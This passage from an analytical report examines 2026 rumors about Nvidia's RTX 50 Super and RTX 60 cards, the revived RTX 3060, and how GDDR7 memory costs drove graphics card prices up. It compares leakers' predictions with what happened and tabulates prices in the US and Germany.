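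Other outlets disagreed about what the partner had received. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5000 Super GPUs rumored to be ready* assumed that "graphics cards" meant GPU chips, which the partner would still have to build into cards. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly on hold* concluded only that development had reached at least the prototype stage. Notebookcheck wrote of "retail hardware", and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs have reached board partners* described completed cards sitting in warehouses. All four were interpreting the same VideoCardz report, so the more definite accounts have no additional evidence.

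The leaked specifications had barely changed since 2025. The table combines them with prices from TweakTown's 2025 article *NVIDIA to EOL the RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti in October*.

| Rumored card | VRAM | Arithmetic units | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price rumored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Super | 18GB, up from 12GB | 6,400, up from 6,144 | 672GB/s, unchanged | 275W, up from 250W | $549–599 |
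| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 24GB, up from 16GB | 8,960, unchanged | 896GB/s, unchanged | 350W, up from 300W | $749–799 |
| RTX 5080 Super | 24GB, up from 16GB | 10,752, unchanged | 1,024GB/s, up from 960GB/s | 415W, up from 360W | $999–1,199 |

Some outlets took an online calculator from Seasonic, which makes power supplies, as a sign that the cards exist. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (2026), Seasonic had listed the two smaller cards since September and had just added the RTX 5080 Super. This is weak evidence, because the power figures had been public for about a year and Seasonic could have taken them from the rumors.

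### What 3GB modules add to the cost of a card

VideoCardz's sources also gave prices for the memory. A 2GB GDDR7 module cost about $20 and a 3GB module between $60 and $70. The RTX 5080 has eight modules, so replacing them all would have this effect:

- memory for the 16GB card = 8 × $20 = $160
- memory for the 24GB card = 8 × $60 to $70 = $480 to $560
- extra cost = $320 to $400

The memory bill at least triples, while VRAM grows by only 50%. If 3GB modules had cost the same per gigabyte as 2GB modules, 24GB would have cost $240. Only $80 of the extra cost is therefore the ordinary price of 8GB more memory, and the other $240 to $320 is a premium for the denser modules. On the RTX 5070, which has six modules, the bill would rise from $120 to between $360 and $420. (Club386 gives $120 as the current memory cost of the RTX 5080, but that is the figure for six modules.)

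These costs are too high for the prices rumored in 2025. The highest rumored price for the RTX 5080 Super was $200 above the RTX 5080's launch price. Even if all $200 went toward memory, it would cover at most 63% of the extra memory cost.

Accounts conflict on who buys the memory, so it is unclear whether Nvidia or its board partners would have to pay. Whoever paid would have to accept a much lower profit or charge more. TechSpot thought that partners buying their own memory would probably build no Super cards if Nvidia made them sell close to its suggested price. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, expected retail prices far above Nvidia's target.

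The $20 figure is surprisingly low. A DDR5 chip of the same capacity cost $50 under contract in September, so a memory maker would have little reason to make GDDR7 for $20. The lower price may come from an older supply agreement, or VideoCardz's sources may have been wrong. TrendForce's similar price ratio may come from the same sources. If 2GB modules actually cost $50 and 3GB modules $70, the extra memory would add only $160 to the cost of an RTX 5080.

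At VideoCardz's prices, Nvidia could have fitted more memory for less money. Sixteen 2GB modules in a clamshell layout would cost $320 and give an RTX 5080 32GB. But this would require a new board design, and it would give a $999 card as much VRAM as the RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched at $1,999.

TweakTown attributed the high price of 3GB modules partly to competition from the RTX PRO 6000 and from Rubin CPX, which Nvidia had already dropped from its roadmap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Rumored To Be Delayed* had identified the laptop version of the RTX 5090 as a more relevant competitor in November 2025. Some 3GB modules were therefore still reaching gamers, but in expensive laptops.

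If Nvidia is waiting for cheaper memory, it may have to wait for years. TechSpot cited an SK Hynix forecast that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030.

### The 24GB RTX 5080 in October and November

In October the rumors focused on a single card. Silva reported that MEGAsizeGPU had claimed Nvidia would end production of the RTX 5090 and introduce a 24GB RTX 5080 for high-end gamers. Late that month, a post at a Board Channels affiliate claimed that the 24GB card would replace the 16GB RTX 5080, possibly in January 2027.

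Within days there was a report that board partners had not received the design materials or test kits they need to develop their own versions of a card. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock*, therefore considered a January launch unlikely. Nvidia could still have announced the card at CES and sold it later.

This is hard to reconcile with the July report. A partner that had finished 24GB cards in July should have had a design for them, so partners should not have been waiting for one in November. Both reports could be true only if TechRadar was right that the partner had received just GPU chips, or if the October card was a different product from the RTX 5080 Super.

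The story changed again on November 11, when *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080* (Lilly, 2026) relayed a claim that Nvidia had scrapped the 24GB RTX 5080 because GDDR7 was too expensive and had reactivated the 16GB model. TecStudio's *Rumor aponta cancelamento da GeForce RTX 5080 de 24 GB* (2026) attributed the cancellation claim to Board Channels, whose affiliate had carried the launch claim about two weeks earlier. The story also appeared in German, in Schilling's *Ein Hin und Her* ("back and forth"). A week later it appeared in French, in *Tout ça pour ça ! NVIDIA annulerait la GeForce RTX 5080 24 Go* (Nerces, 2026), which noted that the 16GB card was cheaper to make. If all these reports began with one forum, their number adds little support to the claim.

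High memory costs are a plausible reason to cancel the card, but 3GB modules had been expensive since at least July. High costs don't explain why Nvidia would plan a launch in October and abandon it in November, unless prices jumped in between. Nvidia had never announced the card. It may have considered the card and changed its mind, or the October post may have been wrong and the talk of cancellation a way to cover the mistake.

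The November claim concerned only the RTX 5080, so it remained unclear what would happen to the two smaller Super cards. In early December, a month before CES 2027, it was still the latest significant news about the refresh.

### How the predictions turned out

The table lists the main predictions about the Super cards, including those from before the February report.

| Date | Origin | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
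|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Leak relayed by TweakTown | Launch in October 2025 | Wrong |
| November 2025 | Uniko's Hardware | Series cancelled | No launch, cancellation unconfirmed |
| November 2025 | MEGAsizeGPU and HKEPC | Launch in the third quarter of 2026 | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Board Channels | Delayed indefinitely | Consistent with events |
| January 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | No new gaming GPU in 2026 | No Super card so far |
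| February 2026 | The Information | No new gaming GPU in 2026 | No Super card so far |
| February 2026 | Report recalled by Notebookcheck | At least one card in the third quarter | Wrong |
| June 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | "Back on track", widely read as 2026 | No launch so far |
| June 2026 | Benchlife | Around CES 2027 at the earliest | Still open |
| June 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead | Fourth quarter of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 | Still open |
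| October 2026 | Board Channels affiliate | 24GB RTX 5080 in January 2027 | Contradicted by Board Channels in November |

Every predicted launch date that has passed was wrong, and the predictions of no launch have held up. Predicting no launch was easier to get right, since a delay can have many causes, while a launch requires memory, a design and a decision from Nvidia all at once. Uniko's Hardware also predicted, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Black Friday could be the right time to buy a new Nvidia*, that existing cards would soon cost more because 2GB modules were becoming more expensive. By January some did, including the RTX 5080.

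MEGAsizeGPU has a mixed record. TechSpot credits the leaker with a good history on Nvidia, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX 5050 9GB reportedly canceled* gives an example. In April, MEGAsizeGPU said the older RTX 3060 would return in June, and the card did reappear in shops. On the Super series, however, the leaker changed position twice between November 2025 and June 2026. Each post may have accurately described Nvidia's plans at the time, but because the leaker predicted both outcomes, one prediction would be right whatever Nvidia did. Notebookcheck also noted that the January post gave no source.

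Reports about what partners have received may be more useful than launch dates, because partners know whether they have a design kit, whereas Nvidia can change a launch date. In November 2025, for example, Benchlife reported that no partner had design information, and no launch followed in the next twelve months.

### RTX 60 in 2027 or 2028

The sources for the RTX 60 series disagree by a year or more.

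| Expected launch | Who expects it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Moore's Law Is Dead, September 2026 | Unnamed sources close to Nvidia |
| Around October 2027 | HWCooling, early 2026 | A reported slip of one year |
| Late 2027 or 2028 | Club386, June 2026 | General expectation, no named source |
| 2028 | Several leakers, September 2026 | Nvidia's focus on data centers and a lack of news about new cards |
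| 2028 or later | Inferred from The Information, February 2026 | Mass production was due at the end of 2027 before an unspecified delay |

HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%* predicted, without naming a month, that the new cards would arrive five years after the RTX 40 series, which went on sale in October 2022.

Moore's Law Is Dead made the most detailed case for an early launch of the RTX 60 series. According to WinFuture's *Nvidia plant Start der GeForce-RTX-60-Serie angeblich doch für H1/2027* (2026), the channel claimed that Nvidia had first planned the series for 2026, then postponed it so that AI chips could use TSMC's factories for as long as possible. The channel also claimed that Nvidia had settled on the first half of 2027 several months earlier and that rumors of a 2028 launch were false. It said its sources knew little beyond the launch window because secrecy was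 unusually strict. Andreadis (2026), in *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date*, reported the same window.

A week later, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a prominent leaker's claim that gaming was taking second place to data-center products. TweakTown wrote the same day that several leakers now pointed to a 2028 release, and that there was little or no information about new GeForce products.

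The claim that the RTX 60 series was originally due in 2026 is hard to believe. A 2026 launch would have come at most 23 months after the RTX 50 series, a shorter gap than before any of the last three generations. The claim also conflicts with the production schedule in The Information's report. For cards to reach shops by June 2027, Nvidia would have had to bring production forward by more than six months rather than delay it.

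A launch in the first half of 2027 would come 23 to 29 months after the first RTX 50 cards, close to the usual interval. A launch in 2028 would make the gap 35 to 47 months, far longer than any of the previous three. The earlier launch would come when, as WinFuture noted, memory suppliers expected the DRAM market to be tighter than ever. Nvidia could still launch early by selling a small number of expensive cards.

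A 2028 launch is more likely than one in early 2027, mainly because The Information's account of the production schedule is more specific than the claims for the earlier date. The lack of detailed leaks also fits 2028 better, although secrecy could also explain it. To launch by June, Nvidia would need to give its board partners design materials well before then, so credible reports that they had received them would be a good reason to reconsider.

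## What Nvidia made and sold to gamers instead

With no RTX 50 Super to sell, board partners filled part of the gap in 2026 with the GeForce RTX 3060 12GB, a card from 2021. Nvidia kept shipping the RTX 50 series, but leakers claimed that it had cut production and, in October, that it had stopped making the RTX 5090.

### The return of the RTX 3060

At CES in January 2026, Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware asked Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang whether restarting production of older GPUs on older manufacturing processes could ease shortages and prices. Huang answered "possibly", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls releasing older GPUs featuring the latest AI tech*. He added that Nvidia might bring its newest AI technology to an earlier generation, though this would take "a fair amount of engineering". He promised to look into it, saying, "It's a good idea."

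The RTX 3060 reappeared in US shops on June 29. Kampman (2026), in *Legacy Nvidia RTX 3060 12GB returns to retail*, presented this as Huang's idea apparently coming true. The plan may predate Huang's idea, as Mujtaba (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's RTX 3060 12 GB Graphics Card Comeback Proves Just How Bad* that reports of a revival had circulated since 2025. The returning card also had none of the new AI hardware that Huang had talked about.

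The RTX 3060 returned to shops in Asia first. *Memory famine compels GPU vendors to re-release 2020 graphics cards* (Liu, 2026) reported on June 11 that it was back on sale there, along with the slower RTX 3050. The US price of the RTX 3060 was $339 on June 29. A week later, *GPUs Too Expensive?* (Lilly, 2026) reported that the online shop Newegg had an MSI version for $329.99, the price Nvidia had set in 2021. Newegg's other RTX 3060 listings started at $425 and shipped from overseas. Lilly thought the card could again become the most used graphics card on Steam, the largest PC game store, if shops kept it in stock at $329.99.

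They did not keep the price. Tom's Hardware's *Resurrected RTX 3060 12GB price jumps 45% in the two months* compared three models on August 27:

| RTX 3060 12GB model | Price on its return | Price in late August | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI Ventus 2X OC | $300 at MSI's store, $340 at Newegg | $480 at both | 60% or 41% |
| Asus Dual V2 OC | $330 | $500 | 52% |
| Gigabyte Windforce OC Rev 2.0 | $340 | $460 | 35% |

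In Germany the cheapest model rose from €330 to €386 in a month. By then the revived card cost slightly more in the US than the RTX 5060, which is two generations newer.

### Why an older card was easier to supply

Samsung makes the RTX 3060's GPU on an 8nm process, so the card uses no TSMC wafers that Nvidia could use for AI products. The card also uses GDDR6, so it does not take GDDR7 needed for the RTX PRO 6000 or the RTX 50 line.

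The RTX 3060 doesn't save memory overall, however. Its 192-bit bus needs six 2GB modules, while an RTX 5060 needs four, so it uses 50% more DRAM. Liu blamed a "memory famine" for the revival, but the revival makes more sense as a way to avoid using TSMC's production lines and GDDR7. If Nvidia had only wanted to stretch its memory supply, it would have done better to make more of the RTX 5050, which has 8GB of the same GDDR6.

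The shortage also affected GDDR6. It comes from the same big memory makers, and TrendForce found that they were winding down its production by October. This probably contributed to the price rise over the summer, although shops may also have raised prices because newer cards were getting more expensive.

It is unclear how long the supply of RTX 3060s will last. Lilly recalled earlier rumors that Nvidia had stopped producing the card. If Samsung has restarted production of the GPU, Nvidia can order more, but if board partners are using up stored chips, the card will disappear again when those run out.

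### How it compares with the RTX 5050 and RTX 5060

| | RTX 3060 12GB | RTX 5050 | RTX 5060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 |
| VRAM | 12GB GDDR6 | 8GB GDDR6 | 8GB GDDR7 |
| Memory bus | 192-bit | 128-bit | 128-bit |
| Memory bandwidth | 360GB/s | 320GB/s | 448GB/s |
| US launch price | $329 | $249 | $299 |
| US price, late August 2026 | $460–500 | $300 | $450–460 |

The RTX 5060 can do about 19.2 trillion calculations a second, 51% more than the RTX 3060's roughly 12.7 trillion, according to Mujtaba. The newer card also draws less power, 145 watts against 170. Peak calculation rates are only a rough guide when chip designs differ, but Tom's Hardware also ranks the RTX 5060 higher. It places the card level with the RTX 3070, a faster card from the RTX 3060's generation, at 1080p and 1440p, the two most common gaming resolutions.

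The RTX 5050 is also faster than the RTX 3060, despite having lower memory bandwidth, according to GamesRadar+'s *The revived RTX 3060 12GB now costs more*. Both newer cards can also use the frame-generation mode that Nvidia promised RTX 50 owners in January, which the RTX 3060 cannot use.

The old card's one clear advantage is its 12GB of VRAM. A game that needs 10GB fits in its memory but not in that of either newer card. Tom's Hardware doubted that the GPU was fast enough to make much use of the extra memory in games. The card was a reasonable choice at $329 for someone who needed 12GB, but at $480 it cost 60% more than an RTX 5050, for a slower GPU and 4GB more memory.

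### The RTX 5050 9GB

Leaks in the spring described another cheap card, an RTX 5050 with 9GB of GDDR7, but Nvidia never announced it. Khan (2026), in *NVIDIA Reportedly Kills RTX 5050 9 GB Before Launch*, gave the rumored specifications as 2,560 arithmetic units and a 96-bit bus. That bus has room for three memory modules, so each would need to hold 3GB. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5050 9GB May Be Dead*, calculated that with modules running at 28 gigabits a second per line, the card would have 336GB/s of memory bandwidth, 5% more than the existing RTX 5050 despite the narrower bus.

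On June 26, the leaker MEGAsizeGPU wrote on X about the 9GB card, "I think it's canceled. Or permanently delayed." The reason given was that Nvidia had reissued the RTX 3060 for the same part of the market, which would make the 9GB card "meaningless for a while". Lilly added that Nvidia had told its board partners nothing more about the card. MEGAsizeGPU had offered only an opinion, although Khan's headline was that Nvidia was killing the card. "For a while" also leaves open a launch once the RTX 3060 has sold out, which Khan thought could happen at the end of 2026.

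Memory prices may have been a bigger obstacle to the 9GB card than the RTX 3060 was. VideoCardz's sources put the price of a 3GB module at $60 to $70 in July, so three would cost $180 to $210, or 72% to 84% of the RTX 5050's $249 launch price. The RTX 3060 also rose above the $300–350 range within two months, which should have made room for the 9GB card again, but Nvidia still didn't launch it. Expensive 3GB modules are a better explanation for that than competition from a card that now cost $480.

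### How far Nvidia cut RTX 50 production

Nvidia has confirmed tight supply but not a production cut. The claims about RTX 50 output differ in size, period and quality of source:

| Date | Source | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Post on Board Channels | 30–40% fewer gaming GPUs than a year earlier | First half of 2026 |
| January 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | Supplies to board partners down 15–20% | Already under way, no start date |
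| January 2026 | Asus | Shortages affected output of the RTX 5070 Ti and 16GB RTX 5060 Ti | Temporary |
| February 2026 | One person cited by The Information | A cut of unstated size | Not given |
| February 2026 | Nvidia | Limited supply would hold back gaming revenue | February 2026 onward |
| October 2026 | Leaked factory notice | No more RTX 5090 cards | October 2026 onward |

The two percentages are hard to combine into one plan. For a cut of 15–20% to leave supply 30–40% below the first half of 2025, supply must already have fallen to between 71% and 88% of its level in that half. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell much less, from about $8.05 billion in the first two quarters of fiscal 2026 (late January to late July 2025) to $7.99 billion in the last two. Nvidia might have sold fewer GPUs at higher prices, or cut supply more deeply after January, but it is just as likely that one of the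 leaks was wrong.

Later results don't show whether Nvidia deliberately held back production, because in May it merged gaming into a broader category, Edge Computing, with workstations, robots and cars. Nvidia said strong workstation sales raised the category's revenue 10% from the previous quarter, but high memory and system prices slowed consumer demand for PCs (quoted in Brosdahl, 2026, *NVIDIA Rolls GeForce Gaming Products into “Edge Computing” Category for Financials*). Three months earlier, Nvidia had described end demand as strong. If gamers were buying less by the spring, board partners may have ordered fewer GPUs, so a fall in shipments would not show that Nvidia had deliberately held back production.

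A reduction of some size is likely, since Nvidia, Asus and the leakers all described short supply. The size remains unknown.

### The reported end of the RTX 5090

On October 10, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* reported a notice that the leaker hongxing2020 attributed to an unnamed factory. According to the notice, Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090 cards, including the versions for China, and a 24GB RTX 5080 would become the top GeForce model. MEGAsizeGPU agreed and wrote that all future supplies of GB202, the RTX 5090's GPU, would go to professional cards, which Silva identified as the RTX PRO 6000, 5500 and 5000. Tom's Hardware called the claim unverified, and Silva wrote that most rumored changes to this GeForce generation had not happened.

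AI demand gave Nvidia a plausible motive to stop making the RTX 5090. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, compared the reported move with Micron's decision to close its consumer brand, Crucial, and concentrate on data centers. But an RTX PRO 6000 uses three times as much GDDR7 as an RTX 5090, so the move would help Nvidia mainly if the GB202 chips that both cards use were scarcer than memory.

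The extra profit might also have been smaller than in 2025. Lilly found that the cheapest RTX 5090 in stock at Best Buy, a US electronics chain, cost $8,044.99, not far below the $8,500 estimated for an RTX PRO 6000 in 2025. Nvidia could have collected some of that money by charging board partners more for the gaming chip. The split of the $8,044.99 between Nvidia, board partners and shops is not public.

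Events the following week seemed to support the leak. Micro Center, a US computer store chain, marked the card "Not Carried", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*. On October 16, WinFuture's *Aus der RTX 5090?* (2026) reported that Nvidia had removed the card from the marketplace on its US website.

Nvidia then denied that it had discontinued the RTX 5090. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) quoted a translation of remarks that Jeff Fisher, the senior vice president in charge of GeForce, made to Taiwanese media at an event in Taipei. Fisher acknowledged that the supply chain and production capacity were "somewhat constrained" but said the card had "certainly not been discontinued" and that Nvidia would keep shipping it. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* that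 Nvidia had not answered requests for official comment from several outlets, including Tom's Hardware.

A named executive is a better source than an anonymous factory notice, even in translation. The quoted words alone don't show that production continued, because a company can keep shipping a card from stock after production ends. But Lilly reports in summary that both manufacturing and shipments continued. If that is right, the notice was wrong or described only a temporary stop. Fisher's mention of production capacity is also consistent with a shortage of GPUs as well as memory.

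Liu (2026), in *Nvidia store quietly pulls the RTX 5080 following RTX 5090 removal*, reported the RTX 5080's disappearance from Nvidia's store on October 30, two weeks after the RTX 5090's. Nvidia said the card was still available but supply was constrained, according to CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026), which cited the games site IGN. By November 1, Nvidia was again listing its own Founders Editions of both cards, but buyers could not order either (WinFuture, *Nach RTX 5090*, 2026).

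WinFuture also relayed a VideoCardz report that Nvidia had sold all its stock of the 16GB RTX 5080 and that shops had about two months' supply. The 24GB model was supposed to replace it, but by mid-November leakers were claiming that the 16GB card was back. A missing listing was therefore good evidence that Nvidia had few cards to sell, but not that it had ended a product.

### Other gaming products in 2026

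Nvidia's main new consumer chip of the year was RTX Spark, a processor for PCs. Nvidia announced it at Computex, Taiwan's annual computer trade show, and Fisher's October remarks came at the chip's launch event. It is probably the product Zuhair had expected in February under the names N1X and N1. PC makers build it into complete machines, such as the Surface Laptop Ultra, so desktop owners can't add it to their existing PCs.

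Nvidia gave existing owners software (DLSS 4.5 and the frame-generation mode for RTX 50 cards) and promoted its G-SYNC Pulsar monitor technology. None of these adds VRAM, whereas the RTX 50 Super cards would have.

### Whether 2026 brought a new GeForce desktop card

In late May, Brosdahl wrote that Nvidia had launched no new graphics card so far that year. The RTX 3060 came back a month later, but it may not count as new because Nvidia had sold it before.

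Strictly defined, a new card is a GeForce model that Nvidia has not sold before. A refresh would count even if it used an existing GPU, as the RTX 40 Super cards did in 2024. The RTX 3060 12GB does not count because it has the same name, GPU and memory as in 2021. The RTX 5050 went on sale in 2025, so it is not a 2026 release, although GamesRadar+ described it as released "this year". By this definition, Nvidia had released no new GeForce desktop card by early December 2026, and The Information's prediction had so far been correct.

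A looser definition would include any new product with a GeForce GPU. In July the board partner Palit announced an RTX 3060 called the Infinity 2 OC, which would make the prediction false by this definition, though Nasir (2026) put "new" in quotation marks in *Palit officially announces RTX 3060 return with 'new' Infinity 2 OC launch*. But board partners release new coolers and circuit boards for existing GPUs all the time, so almost every year would have a new card, and The Information's claim about three decades would mean very little.

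The strict definition is the useful one. A launch in the last weeks of December could still change the result. The most likely candidates were the 9GB RTX 5050, which Khan thought might arrive at the end of the year, and the 24GB RTX 5080, which VideoCardz expected in December or January. Nvidia had announced neither, and with CES due in January it had little reason to launch them earlier.

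## Graphics card prices and PC players during 2026

Gaming card prices rose in the winter of 2025–26, held roughly steady through the spring, and then rose steeply from August. By October 29 the RTX 5080 had reached $2,000, as Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. That was slightly more than the launch price of the RTX 5090, which has twice the memory.

### US and German prices

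The longest consistent price series comes from TechSpot and the review channel Hardware Unboxed. Every month or two they look up the cheapest new card in stock in each of ten countries. Their figures are minimum prices, usually for a plain model at a single shop. TechSpot's February survey (2026) covers November 2025, when cards were cheapest, and February 2026. The July survey (2026) adds April and July, and the August survey (2026) adds August. The October prices come from 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026), a Chinese summary that covers only the top two cards in detail.

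| US price | Launch | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr | Jul | Aug | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | $299 | $290 | $300 | $330 | $340 | $450 | – |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $429 | $400 | $500 | $500 | $570 | $730 | – |
| RTX 5070 | $549 | $480 | $550 | $630 | $600 | $800 | – |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | $730 | $1,000 | $990 | $960 | $1,050 | – |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $980 | $1,400 | $1,300 | $1,250 | $1,550 | $2,200 |
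| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $3,700 | $3,980 | $4,900 | $9,400 |

German prices include value-added tax, while US prices leave out sales tax, so the changes are easier to compare than the levels.

| German price | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr | Jul | Aug | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | €280 | €310 | €305 | €305 | €370 | – |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | €420 | €540 | €540 | €530 | €650 | – |
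| RTX 5070 | €530 | €640 | €580 | €580 | €720 | – |
| RTX 5070 Ti | €750 | €1,000 | €910 | €880 | €1,110 | – |
| RTX 5080 | €1,000 | €1,250 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,340 | €2,100 |
| RTX 5090 | €2,600 | €3,400 | €3,600 | €4,000 | €4,750 | €8,000 |

Prices of the current Nvidia, AMD and Intel cards in the survey rose by an average of 15% between November and February. From April to July they rose by only 2%, and hardly at all excluding the RTX 5090. They then rose by 15% in August, 7% in September and 10% in October, a combined increase of about 35%.

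Prices rose suddenly in August. On August 3, Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) still listed an RTX 5060 at $339 and an RTX 5070 at $629, close to TechSpot's July prices. TechSpot's August prices for the same cards were $450 and $800.

The median price of an RTX 5090 at the US shop Newegg was already $4,299.99 in June, according to Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026), which used price tracking by Tom's Hardware. But TechSpot could still find one for $3,980 in July, so whether the card passed $4,000 before the summer depends on the measure. *Grafikkarten-Preise*, by Vecellio del Monego of the German site ComputerBase, found a similar gap in Germany, where the card cost at least €4,250 on July 31 while the median new offer was above €5,000.

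By autumn, RTX 5090 prices varied so much that the card hardly had a going rate. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) appeared in September, but Hardware Unboxed recorded a US minimum of $6,890 for that month. On September 16, Vecellio del Monego's *GeForce RTX 5090 €* reported some US offers above $7,500. After the card disappeared from US online shops, outside sellers were asking as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. One seller can set the minimum when only a handful of cards are for sale, so the October minimum of $9,400 is a poor guide to what most buyers paid.

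The RTX 5080's median price at Newegg rose only 3% between June and August, while the cheapest US offer TechSpot found rose 24% between July and August. Probably the cheap models sold out and the prices of the expensive ones stayed the same.

WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) reported that prices eased slightly in late November. It also relayed a claim from the forum Board Channels that Nvidia was cutting supplies of gaming GPUs by another 20–30% from November to January, and that manufacturers were advising shops to turn to older cards. If the claim is right, the price drop may be short-lived. However, Board Channels has a mixed record, and Nvidia has not confirmed a cut.

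### How a memory price rise reaches the buyer

A rise in memory prices passes through several companies before it reaches gamers. When Nvidia sells the GPU and memory together, it pays the memory maker and sets a new price for the bundle. The board partner adds the cost of the board, cooler and assembly, plus its own margin, and sells the finished card to a distributor or shop, which adds a markup. When the partner buys the memory itself, it is the first of these companies to pay the higher price.

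In its July survey, TechSpot mentioned rumors that Nvidia had raised the price of its bundles. Shops told the site that 16GB GeForce cards cost them 10–15% more than a few weeks earlier, with smaller increases for cards with less memory. Some board partners warned that prices could eventually rise by as much as 40%.

Late that month Wccftech published what appeared to be Colorful and MSI price lists for wholesalers in China. Günsch, in *Stimmen aus China*, reported increases of up to 20%, and MSI's smallest increase was about 8% in one week. According to Vecellio del Monego's *Radeon-Grafikkarten*, AMD had reportedly waited to see what Nvidia would do and then told its partners that it would pass on higher costs in August. Both reports rest on unnamed sources or unverified documents, but shop prices did rise in August, by an average of 19% for GeForce cards and 11% for AMD's Radeon cards.

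Much of the delay was due to existing stock. In July, shops were still selling cards they had bought months earlier. Higher prices had slowed sales, so this stock lasted longer, and shops could keep prices steady until they had to reorder.

Memory is also only part of a graphics card's cost, whereas a stick of DDR5 is little more than memory chips on a small board. DDR5 prices more than quadrupled in the eight months to July, while the average card cost 16% more than its launch price, adjusted for exchange rates and local taxes. If a $600 card contained $50 worth of memory, quadrupling the memory price would add $150, or 25%, before any company added a margin to the increase.

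Those margins can matter as much as the memory itself. In February TechSpot found that AMD's 16GB cards had risen by $40 to $50, and offered two explanations. If AMD passed on only the extra cost, memory prices might have doubled. If AMD and the others kept their usual percentage margins, a 50% rise in memory prices would be enough. Taking $50 as the increase, the two cases work out as follows:

- cost passed on without margin: memory goes from $50 to $100, and the card rises by $50
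- cost passed on with margin: memory goes from $50 to $75, and the card still rises by $50

The $50 starting cost is derived from TechSpot's estimate and is not a published AMD figure. In the second case, half of the extra money the buyer pays goes to companies between the memory maker and the buyer. TechSpot also could not rule out that partners, distributors and shops had raised prices on cards they had already made or bought, simply because the market allowed it.

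### Memory, AI buyers, tariffs and missing models

The table shows each card's price increase divided by its VRAM, which is one way to test the effect of memory. It uses TechSpot's US prices for August.

| Card | Memory | Above launch price | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8GB GDDR6 | $51 | $6 |
| RTX 5060 | 8GB GDDR7 | $151 | $19 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8GB GDDR7 | $121 | $15 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16GB GDDR7 | $301 | $19 |
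| RTX 5070 | 12GB GDDR7 | $251 | $21 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB GDDR7 | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB GDDR7 | $551 | $34 |
| RTX 5090 | 32GB GDDR7 | $2,901 | $91 |
| Radeon RX 9060 XT 16GB | 16GB GDDR6 | $111 | $7 |
| Radeon RX 9070 | 16GB GDDR6 | $81 | $5 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 16GB GDDR6 | $151 | $9 |
| Intel Arc B580 | 12GB GDDR6 | $61 | $5 |

Prices for five of the seven cards with GDDR7 had risen by $15 to $21 per gigabyte of memory, while prices for all the cards with GDDR6 had risen by less than $10 per gigabyte. TechSpot had earlier estimated that a tripling of GDDR7 prices would add at least $250 to the price of a 16GB Nvidia card and about $200 to that of a 12GB one, which was close to the actual increases.

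TechSpot attributed the smaller price rises for Radeon cards to their older memory and AMD's different margins. The RTX 5050 helps separate these explanations because it is an Nvidia card that also uses older GDDR6 memory. In August its price moved like a Radeon's, which suggests that memory mattered more than brand. But in October the cheapest RTX 5050 in the US rose from $310 to $420, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), although most other countries saw only small increases. GDDR6 prices had reportedly risen by just 8–10% in the third quarter, so something other than memory costs must have caused most of the US increase, possibly a local shortage or buyers switching from more expensive cards.

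The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti give a cleaner comparison because they have the same GPU and differ mainly in memory. Nvidia launched them $50 apart, but the US price gap grew to $60 in November, $150 in February, $210 in July and $230 in August. The extra 8GB therefore cost $180 more in August than at launch, an increase of about $22 a gigabyte. The gap between the two versions of AMD's RX 9060 XT grew from $50 at launch to $100 in August, an increase of about $6 a gigabyte. Both results are close to those in the table.

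Even this comparison does not isolate the cost of memory. Buyers wanted the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti much more than the 8GB one, which often sold below its launch price in the first half of the year. Shops therefore had to restock the 16GB card more often, at newer and higher prices. VideoCardz reported in July that 2GB modules cost $20 each, which would put the extra 8GB at only $80. Either the modules cost much more than that, or scarcity and markups accounted for much of the $230.

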